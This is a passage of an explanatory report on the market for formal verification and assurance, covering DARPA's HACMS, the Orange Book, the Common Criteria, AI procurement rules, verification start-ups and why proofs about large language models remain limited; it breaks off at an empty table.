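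Refusing to buy drones without formal assurance can work well for the army when the order is large, since the maker would give up $300,000 to keep a $1 million profit. But on an order of 200 drones the maker would earn only $200,000, so it would turn the order down unless the price rose. The US government has tried both funding research and refusing to buy, and small orders were a major reason refusal ran into trouble.

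### What HACMS proved

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether formal methods could keep hackers out of vehicles. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe three 18-month phases. A Red Team of professional hackers had six weeks to attack the vehicles at the start and again after each phase, with full access to the source code. In the first round they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They cut a hobby quadcopter off from its operator in mid-flight and took control of it.

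The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and proved three properties:

- The software is free of the memory errors that attackers commonly exploit.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The Red Team could not break into the new version. Jamming the radio would still have worked, because the last property covers only messages that arrive.

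The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers thought it was immune to attack until the Red Team reached its flight-control computer. Replacing all of its software was impractical, so the researchers used the verified seL4 kernel to divide one of its computers into sealed partitions. One partition ran verified code and another ran unverified camera software. The Red Team was given full control of the camera partition but could not escape it or disturb the flight. DARPA adds that the team repeated this attack in the air with two test pilots on board. Fisher and colleagues describe an in-flight attack only on the quadcopter, where the attack destroyed only the camera software.

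These proofs did not cover a learned component, and the tests excluded physical attacks and faulty hardware. But the design would suit a neural network well, because engineers could put the network in the unverified partition and use a verified monitor to limit what it can do. In its last phase, HACMS built such a monitor, which overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The monitor worked even when the camera came with malware installed.

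### What the Pentagon bought afterwards

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would start requiring proofs in their contracts. Contractors would then have to learn the methods and could reuse them for civilian products such as insulin pumps.

Engineers adopted some of the technology. DARPA reports that it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) lists Boeing and Collins Aerospace among the companies that use seL4. The effect on purchasing rules was much weaker. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, credits HACMS with a clause in a defence authorisation act that directed the Pentagon to study such methods but did not require them in contracts. In 2025, the National Academies still saw the difficulty of writing specifications and proofs as a major limit on the use of these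 methods, and suggested that agencies fund teaching and easier tools.

DARPA has also funded research on learned components through its Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2018 and supported several neural-network verifiers. In one project, engineers added monitors that could slow or stop a taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network using camera images. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes two newer DARPA programmes: ANSR, which develops new algorithms for trustworthy learning systems, and PROVERS, which tries to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers. The paper suggests that the Army help guide both programmes. This could make the results more useful to soldiers, but suppliers could not rely on such guidance as they could on a purchase order.

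### The Orange Book

The American government began refusing computers without assurance in the 1980s. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine without seeing each other's secrets. In 1972, a panel of experts estimated that the lack of such machines cost $100 million a year. At first the Pentagon paid contractors to develop them. In the late 1970s it decided to rate commercial products instead, hoping that companies would compete for high ratings.

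The criteria appeared in 1983 in a document known as the Orange Book. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the number of evaluations in each class:

| Class | Main requirement it adds | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who sees their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry labels such as "secret", which users can't override | 28 |
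| B2 | A formal model states the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument shows that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A computer-assisted proof shows that the design fits the model | 4 |

Only four of the 76 evaluations involved a proof, and some products were evaluated several times. Even an A1 proof covered only the design. A draft included a higher class, A2, with proofs about the code, but the final version left it as an idea for the future.

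The high classes failed mainly because they had too few customers. Lipner saw this first-hand as the manager who cancelled an A1 project at the computer maker Digital Equipment. The company conceived the system in 1981 but did not have it ready for outside trials until late 1989. By then its hardware was old, it could not connect to Ethernet networks, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. Export controls would also have made it hard to sell abroad. Honeywell got an A1 rating for its SCOMP computer but sold fewer than 30 of the original version. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company dropped the formal work.

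Commercial customers could have shared the cost if they had wanted the same product, but the Orange Book tied stronger evidence to military features. A bank that wanted a proof would also have had to pay for a system of secrecy labels, even though it worried more about people altering its records.

Vendors also found the ratings hard to predict. A draft had named IBM's RACF as an example of a C2 product, but the evaluators gave it C1. They also demanded extensive design documents for C2 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation at that level. Lipner recalls that companies had to hire people to write documents that their programmers never used.

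In 1987, the government settled for a lower rating, C2, and told agencies that handled national security information to use systems that met it by 1992. This led vendors to have more products evaluated. They completed 20 evaluations up to 1990 and 56 over the next eight years, mostly of their standard products. The officials behind the Orange Book had expected vendors to start at C2 and move on to higher ratings, but few did. When independent researchers began publishing security flaws in the late 1990s, the evaluated products turned out to be no harder to attack than unevaluated ones.

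### The Common Criteria

Other countries had written their own rules, so vendors had to pay for a separate evaluation in each market. The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced these schemes around 1999. Its seven levels run from EAL1, which requires only functional tests, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of undated course slides from the University of Texas, puts an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000–170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000–750,000 and one to two years.

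Recognition abroad was the biggest advantage of a Common Criteria certificate, but member countries had agreed to accept each other's evaluations only up to EAL4. A vendor that paid for a formal proof got a certificate that other countries did not have to honour in full. In the United States, commercial laboratories could not test the parts of a product that went beyond EAL4, so the vendor had to go to the National Security Agency. An engineer who had worked on such evaluations told Jackson (*The Common Criteria*, 2007) that evaluation was a business decision for vendors.

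From July 2002, American agencies had to choose evaluated products for national security systems. The number of evaluated products rose from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 four years later, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. But of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the list of them did not include the latest versions, and seven that it lacked products they needed. The policy let agencies apply for case-by-case deferrals for these reasons.

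Officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that the average evaluation led to two or three fixes. But a vendor could also deal with a flawed feature by removing it from the evaluation. Nobody had collected figures on whether the programme made products safer, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with the vendors.

The American scheme, NIAP, has since moved further away from proof. In 2014, it concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. It now has laboratories test specific features against a "protection profile", a fixed list of requirements for one type of product. NIAP (2023) advertises this as faster, cheaper and more predictable. That helps most vendors, but a vendor that proves more than the profile requires does not get a higher rating.

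### When a mandate outruns supply

A mandate can fail if suppliers expect the buyer to waive it. Suppose the army announces that it will buy only verified drones. A proof costs the maker $300,000 and earns it $1 million if the army enforces the rule, but nothing if the army waives it. If the maker thinks there is an 80% chance of a waiver, the proof is worth an expected $200,000, which is less than it costs. If every maker reasons this way, no verified drones will exist when the army needs them, and the army will have to grant the waiver. Suppliers of high-security computers described much the same experience, saying that agencies asked for strong security and then waived or weakened the requirement.

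Refusing all waivers would have been difficult too, because agencies needed working computers. The mandates that increased supply, C2 and the 2002 rule, required things that vendors could add to their ordinary products, and they led to modest improvements but no proofs.

Britain had more success with proof when the buyer ordered a whole system. In 1991, the Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard, 00-55, that required formal methods for safety-critical software. It led to SHOLIS, a system that helps naval crews operate helicopters safely from ships. According to the National Academies, the prover could take days on a single part of the program in the 1990s. By 2011, Britain's air traffic control company had iFACTS, a system with 250,000 lines of code, and computers could check more than 150,000 of the claims in its proofs in about three hours. A customer that orders a custom system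 pays for its development, so the supplier, unlike Digital Equipment, doesn't need other buyers to recover the cost of the proof.

Suppliers know how to produce proofs about the monitors and partitions used with learned components, so a purchaser could already demand them. If a purchaser demanded a proof about an entire large language model, suppliers would only ask for waivers.

### What governments ask of AI vendors

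In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda that set general rules for how American agencies use and buy AI. M-25-21 covers use. For "high-impact" systems, which affect people's rights or safety, it requires tests before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. M-25-22 covers purchasing and directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance, protect government data and avoid dependence on one vendor. A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires vendors of large language models to supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model, as part of a policy against ideological bias.

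None of these memoranda calls for a formal proof. M-25-21 even lets agencies without access to the underlying model test it by sending it queries and studying the outputs. That is reasonable for testing, but it is not enough to formally verify a network.

Britain's rules are lighter. A 2024 procurement policy note gives departments optional questions to ask bidders about whether they used AI to write the tender or will use it to deliver the service. The government's *AI Playbook*, from February 2025, gives further advice on testing and buying AI, but neither document requires formal evidence.

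In the EU, a group of procurement experts backed by the European Commission published voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, follows the AI Act and makes the supplier responsible for risk management, data quality, records, accuracy and robustness. A supplier could offer a proof as part of its evidence, but the clauses give it no reason to. Once the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, the Act itself will bar public authorities from using any such system that should be in the EU's database but isn't, though a provider can register a system without proving anything about it.

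In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call on governments to demand much more from developers of the most capable models. They recommend that public contracts require outside audits, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence, and that developers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, and could gain business from such rules.

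Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance by how much an auditor can see and how much it must take on trust. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires the auditor to see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, but Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. A government that required those levels today would repeat the mistake of A1. It would do better to start with the research and pilot projects they propose.

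These would be audits, not proofs, but they could help verification indirectly, because an auditor with access to a model's internals could also run a verifier on parts of it. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* expects pressure from purchasers to help assessors get such access, but says direct government action may also be needed.

### SOC 2 and the cheapest acceptable certificate

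Private companies already refuse software without assurance, usually by asking for a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's report on how a service provider protects its customers' data. As businesses moved their data to outside providers, they needed a way to check those providers. Many relied on SAS 70, an older audit designed for controls that affect financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced SOC 2 around 2011 as a better fit. No general law requires it, but large companies' purchasing departments ask for it so often that many start-ups get a report to win their first big customer.

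A Type 1 report describes whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. Every report covers security. Coverage of processing accuracy is optional, and including it would not show that a neural network's answers are right.

One audit can serve many customers. Suppose a software company has 200 customers, and each would spend $10,000 on its own inspection, for a total of $2 million. If the company instead buys one report for $50,000 and each customer spends $500 reading it, the total falls to $150,000.

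However, the company chooses the auditor and pays for the report. If a lenient firm charges $15,000 and customers only check that a report exists, the company saves $35,000 by hiring that firm. A customer that insisted on a better auditor might delay its own purchase, while the other 199 would share the benefit, so each has a reason to accept whatever the others accept. Reading a Type 2 report gives customers some protection, because it lists the auditor's tests and any failures. A certificate that states only a pass gives them less information.

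AI certificates are starting to follow the same path. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have obtained certification to ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, and Microsoft has written it into its rules for some suppliers of AI systems. ElevenLabs used AIUC-1 certification to get insurance for its voice agents. But an AI certificate does not yet seem to be a routine condition of sale. Trust Atlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)*, an anonymous guide for buyers, says that even security-conscious customers usually ask whether the hardware and operating system under an AI product are certified, not whether the AI application is.

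If customers come to treat ISO 42001 as they treat SOC 2, developers will have a reason to document their practices but little reason to prove anything about their systems. A large customer could change that by contractually requiring proof of a specific property. For example, a bank could require proof that an AI agent's payments stay within a daily limit, and the vendor's smaller customers could then rely on the same proof.

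## The companies that sell verification, and their customers

If a customer demands proof that an AI agent's payments stay within a limit, the vendor can hire specialists to write the proof, because the limit is implemented in ordinary code. Vendors that need a proof about a neural network have much less choice. The companies that offer one are small, and some of the best known have moved into testing or defence work.

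Verification start-ups announce funding far more often than sales. Funding shows that investors expect customers to want proofs eventually, but only sales are evidence of current demand.

### Companies that verify neural networks

Alessio Lomuscio, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, founded Safe Intelligence in 2021. Its software checks neural networks and decision trees that work on images or tables of data. The company raised £4.15 million in 2025 and offered its tools through an early-user programme. Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* gives two possible uses, lending decisions and self-flying cargo aircraft, but names no customers.

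According to the company profile on AI Engineer's page for the talk *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* (2026), Safe Intelligence reported in 2025 that it had checked image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, about twice the size of the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. It could do so partly because its method tests for something easier, whether a classifier can handle rotated, resized or shifted images. Four numbers describe all of those changes, whereas describing independent changes to each pixel can take a million.

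Rotation is one example of how such a method can work. If the correct label leads by at least 0.1 at every whole degree, and the lead can't change by more than 0.05 within half a degree, then the correct label wins at every angle in between. The argument fails if the network's output can change faster than that. According to AI Engineer's profile, the guarantee holds only under specified conditions.

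In 2026 Safe Intelligence launched a second product, Spec27, which tests AI agents. The customer describes how an agent should behave, and Spec27 generates test cases, including reworded and hostile inputs, but it doesn't prove anything about the agent. Willmott, who runs the company, explains in *Spec27* that it didn't extend its older methods because language models and their range of inputs are enormous, a tiny change in wording can completely change the answer, and customers often have no access to the model itself. Spec27 needs only an ordinary user's access. It was free at launch, so it is not yet evidence that anyone will pay.

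The French company Numalis has a longer record of paid work. According to its *Ensuring technology serves society's best interests*, it began in 2015 by checking the accuracy of calculations in aircraft software, then moved to neural networks with support from the French defence procurement agency. Numalis' *Projects Consortium* lists 14 projects since 2018, 12 of them sponsored by public bodies such as the European Commission, the procurement agency and the European Space Agency. SNCF, the state railway, sponsored another because it wanted to validate networks that read trackside signals, and the missile maker MBDA sponsored the last. One of the EU projects was the search for practical ways to meet EASA's learning-assurance objectives.

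MBDA later also invested in Numalis, joining the aerospace group Safran, a defence ministry fund and the venture fund of La Banque Postale in a €5 million round in 2023. Numalis said the round would help turn its technological lead into commercial success. By June 2026 Numalis was also certifying how well its clients' employees understand AI, according to Business France.

LatticeFlow has changed the most. Its founders include Martin Vechev, whose group at ETH Zurich developed some of the first practical verifiers for neural networks. But when the company announced a $12 million funding round in 2022, its product found errors in computer-vision models and their data, and its customers included Siemens Mobility. The platform it launched in July tests, attacks and monitors AI systems, including agents, and links the results to more than 40 sets of rules and standards (LatticeFlow AI, 2026).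 Named customers include the software company SAP, the energy company Axpo and the financial-technology firm Unique AI.

LatticeFlow is also unusual in having public prices. SAP's *Measure and manage AI risk across the entire AI lifecycle* lists a standard edition for three systems at a one-time €99,000 and a professional edition for ten systems at €180,000 a year. The professional edition works out at €18,000 per system per year, a small fraction of the $300,000 the drone maker's proof cost. Customers get test results, not proofs, and another language model grades some of the results. This is apparently enough for companies that mainly need evidence for a regulator or a board.

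Daedalean, which helped EASA develop learning assurance, sold the learned components themselves. The drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of the company in January 2026 for about $225 million, according to Aerospace Testing International. Civil work is to continue, but Destinus also wants Daedalean's technology for interceptors and cruise missiles, and Daedalean's chief executive now runs its military programmes. In AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025), a Destinus spokesperson said the company was "fully focused" on uncrewed aircraft, primarily for defence. EASA has no authority over military aircraft, so a defence buyer can pay for Daedalean's engineering years before any civil certificate is issued.

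| Company | What it sells now | Who is known to have paid for its work | Investment or sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Intelligence | Network verification; tests of AI agents | No named customers | £4.15 million (2025) |
| Numalis | Network verification; certification of staff | Mostly public bodies; also SNCF and MBDA | €5 million (2023) |
| LatticeFlow | Tests, monitoring and governance | SAP, Axpo, Unique AI | $12 million (2022) |
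| Daedalean | Vision and navigation for aircraft | Now part of Destinus | Sold for about $225 million |

The $225 million is the only large sum here, and Destinus paid it for engineers and aircraft technology, not for a business that sells proofs. Public research institutes also compete for the few industrial customers. CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs guaranteed* (2022) describes how the engineering company Technip Energies went to the institute for help validating its networks.

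### Companies that prove code

Investors have put much more money into companies that prove properties of programs, especially programs written by AI. The largest investment of 2026 went to Axiom, which trains AI models to write proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid steps. Axiom raised $200 million in March at a $1.6 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026).

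Axiom's intended customers have changed. In 2025 its founder, Carina Hong, told potential investors that it would sell to hedge funds and quantitative traders, The Information reported. By the March funding round, Madrona's *Axiom Math and the Founders Who Work at the Frontier*, written by one of Axiom's investors, described the company's task as verifying AI-generated code. Sacra's *Axiom Math* put the company's revenue at zero in early 2026.

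SiliconANGLE reports that Axiom can ensure that any function an AI model writes always returns the correct answer. That is true only if somebody has defined "correct". If the specification for a function that sorts numbers requires only that the output be in increasing order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A payroll system may need thousands of such conditions, and its owner may discover some of them only when an employee complains.

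Other companies in this group are at a similar stage:

| Company | Product | Money from investors | Known users or intended customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom | Proofs in Lean, increasingly about AI-written code | $64 million (2025), $200 million (2026) | First traders, then companies that use AI-written code |
| Harmonic | An AI model, Aristotle, that writes proofs in Lean | $295 million by the end of 2025 | Mainly mathematicians so far |
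| &Truth | Proofs about code in several languages | $70 million (2026) | None named |
| Pramaana | Proofs that an answer follows from a set of rules | $27 million (2026) | Tax, medicine, security and financial compliance |
| Theorem | AI-assisted proofs about code | $6 million (2026) | Worked with Anthropic on 123 software libraries |
| Sequent | A search tool for proofs that code obeys safety rules | $2.2 million (2026) | None named |

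Upstarts Media lists Harmonic, co-founded by Vlad Tenev of the share-trading company Robinhood, as a competitor of Axiom. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) and *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) are the sources for the figures on the two most recent entrants to the market. &Truth plans to give away its basic libraries, so it will have to charge for something built on top of them.

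Traders are a sensible first market for verification, because a bug in a trading program can lose the owner's money within seconds. Silverman's *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments* reports that Logos, another start-up, wants to make AI-written code reliable enough for algorithmic trading. A trader could use verification to prove that a program never exceeds its position limit, but not that its strategy will make money.

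Many potential customers of companies that sell verification may prefer something cheaper. Logical Intelligence sells formal verification, but it also advertises a bug-finding agent to people who are "not convinced" that their code needs a proof. The agent costs less and avoids the overhead of formal verification.

### Answers that come with a proof

Pramaana sells a system that checks a language model's answers against a field's rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026), the company first rewrites those rules in a formal language. An ordinary language model then answers a user's question, the system restates the answer as a formal claim, and a proof engine tries to derive the claim from the rules. The user gets the answer if the engine finds a proof. Otherwise, the system withholds it and identifies the rule that the claim breaks.

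A simplified American tax rule shows the steps. Suppose a parent gets a $1,000 credit for each child who is under 17 at the end of the year and has lived with the parent for more than half of it. Engineers might write this as

credit = $1,000 × number of children with age < 17 and nights at home > 182

A mother asks about her 16-year-old daughter, who spent 200 nights at boarding school and 165 at home. The language model tells her she gets the credit. The system turns this into the claim that a 16-year-old child who spent 165 nights at home earns $1,000. The engine can't prove the claim because 165 is less than the required 182, so the system withholds the answer.

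The answer was right, though, because American tax rules generally count time away at school as time at home. The engineers left that rule out, and here the only result is that the mother gets no answer. If their mistake had been to write "age ≤ 17", the system would prove that parents of 17-year-olds get the credit, and the proof would make the wrong answer more convincing.

A language model can also mistranslate the question. If the daughter turned 17 in December, the model might record her age as 16, because she was 16 for most of the year. The engine would then produce a valid proof based on the wrong age. Nothing in the proof would reveal the mistake, so the system would have to show the user the facts it had assumed and ask her to confirm them.

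Pramaana's founders reduce the first risk by having experts oversee each field. Danny Werfel, a former head of the US tax authority, advises on tax. The founders also point to Catala, a French project that has turned parts of the country's tax and benefit law into code. Catala's programmers work with lawyers and write each piece of code next to the legal text it implements, which makes omissions easier to spot.

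Some rules can't be translated into formal logic. American businesses can deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, and no formula settles whether a particular dinner qualifies. Medical diagnosis is even harder to formalize. A clinical protocol may specify which drug to give for pneumonia, but proving that the drug follows from the diagnosis doesn't show that the patient has pneumonia.

Pramaana reports that it has not yet given a confidently wrong verified answer. To judge this claim, a customer would need to know who checked the answers and how many questions Pramaana answered, because a system that withheld every answer would also make no errors. If it answered 400 of 1,000 questions without a mistake, its error rate on answered questions is probably below 0.75%, but the customer still has to deal with the other 600.

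Amazon sells a similar check to customers of Bedrock, its service for building on AI models. The customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and language models extract variables and logical rules from it, which the customer then reviews and tests. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, several language models translate the exchange into logic, and a solver checks it against the rules. If the translations disagree too much, the system reports that the exchange is ambiguous.

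Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99% for these checks. An accuracy rate isn't normally necessary for a logic solver, but it is here because language models translate for the solver and can make mistakes. Even at 99%, a company that checked 100,000 answers a month would get about 1,000 wrong verdicts. Amazon charges by the amount of text it checks, which is clearer evidence of a market than a funding round, though Amazon doesn't publish the revenue.

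### Amazon, chipmakers and smart contracts

Amazon's largest use of formal methods is for its own cloud business. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes engineers who wrote precise models of their designs and had a program explore every sequence of events in small versions of them. In DynamoDB, a database service, this exposed a bug that reviews and tests had missed. The bug could lose data and took at least 35 steps to trigger. The method checks the design, so programmers can still introduce mistakes in the code.

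Amazon's automated reasoning group also built Zelkova, which translates a customer's access rules into logic and answers questions such as whether anyone outside the company can read a particular folder. Rungta's *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022) is named for the number of questions the system handles. (SMT is a type of logic solver.) The basic check for outside access comes free with the service. Amazon can recover the cost from customers who stay because their data doesn't leak.

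Proof can also make a product faster. Programmers are often afraid to optimise cryptographic code because a shortcut may introduce an error that tests miss. Amazon's engineers proved that an optimised version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, gave correct results. This version had 33–94% higher throughput than the old code on Amazon's own processors, depending on key length. The company therefore gained from the proof even if the old code had no bugs.

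Chipmakers started buying formal verification after users found in 1994 that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers wrongly. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Unlike a software company, which can send out a correction, a chipmaker can't rewire a chip it has already sold. Arithmetic also has an unusually clear specification, since the result of a division must equal the exact quotient, rounded in a prescribed way. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009), Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had made proof the main check on the part of the chip that does arithmetic and had dropped much of the usual testing.

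Chipmakers usually license verification tools for a fixed period from design-software companies such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. In 2014 Cadence bought Jasper, a specialist in formal verification, for about $170 million. Jasper already had chipmakers as paying customers, yet the price was less than Axiom raised in one funding round.

The other established market is for verifying smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Certora, an Israeli company founded in 2018, proves properties such as "the contract never owes depositors more than it holds". Investors put $36 million into it in 2022. Aave, a lending service that its token holders govern by public vote, has paid Certora from a public treasury under contracts worth more than $1 million a year. Certora made its proving software open source in 2025, which suggests that customers pay largely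 for people who can write good specifications.

Nethermind's work on a pool of customers' deposits supports this. Its engineers found a rounding error and a fault that could lock out a legitimate user while writing the specification, before they had proved anything. Nethermind's other projects mostly concern shared components that check or run other programs, for clients such as ZKsync and Succinct.

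Smart-contract owners bear only part of the losses from a failure. Suppose a contract holds $500 million, and a proof cuts the yearly chance of losing it all from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is $2.5 million a year, but most of it goes to depositors. If the owners would lose only $50 million, their share of the saving is $250,000 a year, which may be less than the proof costs. They may still buy the proof to attract deposits. Contract code is usually public, so a careful depositor can check what the proof covers.

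Proofs do not address the largest source of losses. Nethermind estimates that around 80% of the blockchain industry's losses in 2025 began outside the blockchain, for example with stolen keys. Runtime Verification, another company that sells formal methods, describes the theft of $292 million from KelpDAO in April 2026, in which every audited component on the blockchain worked as specified.

The drone maker's detector differs from these products on each point that makes proof worth buying:

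| Product | What the specification covers | Who loses money if it fails | How long the proof stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access rules | Whether an outsider can reach the data | The customer, then Amazon through lost business | The tool serves every customer |
| Arithmetic in a chip | The exact result, correctly rounded | The chipmaker | For every copy, and partly for the next design |
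| Smart contract | Whether it can pay what it owes | Depositors, then its owners | For every transaction until the code changes |
| Drone's obstacle detector | Small changes to sample images | People the drone hits, and the maker for its share | Until the next retraining |

Amazon and Intel bought proofs without any regulator telling them to, because they stood to lose a lot of money quickly and knew what to prove. The drone maker could come closest to their position by proving its monitor correct, though it would still bear only part of the losses. The monitor has a clear specification and does not have to change when the model is retrained.

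### Why demand for outside assurance is low

Most companies that use AI don't buy outside assurance of any kind, including tests and audits. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, studied the reasons in its March 2026 report on demand. It found that regulation, liability and market expectations create demand, and that all of them are still too weak. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, lists four obstacles:

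- Regulators haven't made clear what they expect.
- Companies don't know what outside assurance can offer.
- Developers worry about exposing confidential systems.
- Few people understand the risks of the newest systems.

In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, a summary from the AI insurer Armilla, Wahl (2026) writes that large developers have their own testing teams and may see little need for outsiders.

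These findings rest on expert opinion. According to Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, the project drew on consultations through 2025 and a working group. The group includes staff from Microsoft, Mastercard and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as from Credo AI, Eticas and Resaro, which sell assurance or related tools. They know the market well, but sellers may be quicker to blame customers' ignorance than their own products or prices.

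Pratt also reports votes from a workshop in Glasgow that the organisation co-hosted. Of 76 respondents, 46% chose legislation as a promising way to raise demand and 41% chose greater transparency, a difference of about four people. Insurance and legal protection for assured systems were less popular. Of those attending, 52% named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. People at a conference on AI standards probably favour standards and laws more than the average buyer does.

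Weak incentives seem to explain the low demand for assurance better than ignorance does. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* observes that a car dealer who won't give a crash rating loses business, while an AI vendor who offers no comparable evidence "loses nothing". Even a buyer who fully understood the risks would have no standard figure to ask for. A careful evaluation designed for one system is hard to compare with others, and it is expensive enough that large companies can afford it but most small ones can't.

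Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to proof than to testing, because a verifier needs the network itself. Spec27 is easier to sell because it needs only an ordinary user's access, but that access is not enough for a proof.

Defence is a partial exception. Imperial College London finds that demand for AI assurance in British defence and security comes partly from how serious errors can be and the need to check suppliers' claims, though slow purchasing and lack of funds limit it. An army that buys a faulty drone suffers many of the consequences itself, which may be why defence bodies so often back network verification.

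Market-size figures make demand for proof look larger than it is. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market and puts their 2024 contribution to the economy at about £1.01 billion. That total covers assurance services in general, and independent assessors are a relatively small part of the market.

### What investors are betting on

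Investment in 2026 went overwhelmingly toward assuring AI-written code. Axiom, &Truth, Theorem and Sequent raised about $278 million that year to prove code or mathematics, and Pramaana raised another $27 million to check answers. The last known rounds of Safe Intelligence and Numalis, which verify neural networks, were both before 2026 and totaled about $11 million.

The preference for verifying programs makes commercial sense. A program has a structure that a proof can follow, its owner can usually hand it over, and language models have made proofs much cheaper to write. Customers also don't need to trust the model that wrote the code, because the companies can check each program separately. The companies can sell more of these checks as AI writes more software.

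Some of the investment is also a bet on better AI. Axiom trains its AI on its checked proofs, so its investors could profit from a model that reasons well even if few companies ever buy verified code. Its lead investor, Menlo Ventures, is also a major investor in Anthropic, whose models write much of the code that needs checking. That connection could bring Axiom customers, but also competition. Anthropic has already shown that Claude can write such proofs, and if an AI developer included them in its programming tools, start-ups would have less to sell.

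Researchers, like funding, are moving toward code verification. Clark Barrett of Stanford University helped create Reluplex, the verifier used for the well-known proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* lists him as a co-founder of &Truth, which proves properties of code.

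## What could be formally assured in a general-purpose model

No company is known to sell a proof that a large language model behaves safely, and nobody yet knows how to produce one. A customer who wants formal assurance of a general-purpose model has to settle for something narrower, such as a bound on how the model answers one prompt or a proof about the software around it.

### Why proofs about small networks don't carry over

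The first obstacle is size. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times as large as the biggest network in the 2026 verification competition. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard tools must hold both the network's weights and their own working matrices in the memory of one graphics processor. In one test, verifying a network with one hidden layer and 4 GB of weights took almost 27 GB of memory.

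Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried splitting the work between two processors. One method halved the memory but relied on cruder interval bounds, which loosen with depth. The bounds were off by about 2 to 6 for networks with four layers and by more than 700 for a network with six. A 70-billion-parameter language model typically has about 80 layers. Another method left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by only 34–39%.

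Language models also contain operations that verifiers handle badly. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that two standard parts of a transformer, softmax and LayerNorm, use exponentials and divisions, which linear arithmetic can't represent exactly. A verifier can use sound bounds on these operations instead, but may then fail to prove some true properties of the model.

Text is also a difficult input. Ten tokens (words or parts of words) from the vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 model, can form about 10^47 different prompts, so researchers usually vary the numbers that represent each token instead of the words. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied them by 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. A region that small contains no other sentence, so a proof about it covers only the original prompt. The paper also tested a region spanned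 by five paraphrases of a sentence, but on a much smaller model.

Most tasks have no formal definition of a correct or harmless answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. A developer could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs from a network. Simpler rules are easy to get around. A rule against stating a dose above the maximum on a medicine's label would allow "take the whole packet", and would block some doses that a cancer specialist might legitimately recommend.

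### The largest models with a proved property

In October 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still described the verification of language models as mostly probing and testing. The strongest formal results concern very limited properties:

| Model | Parameters | Property | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
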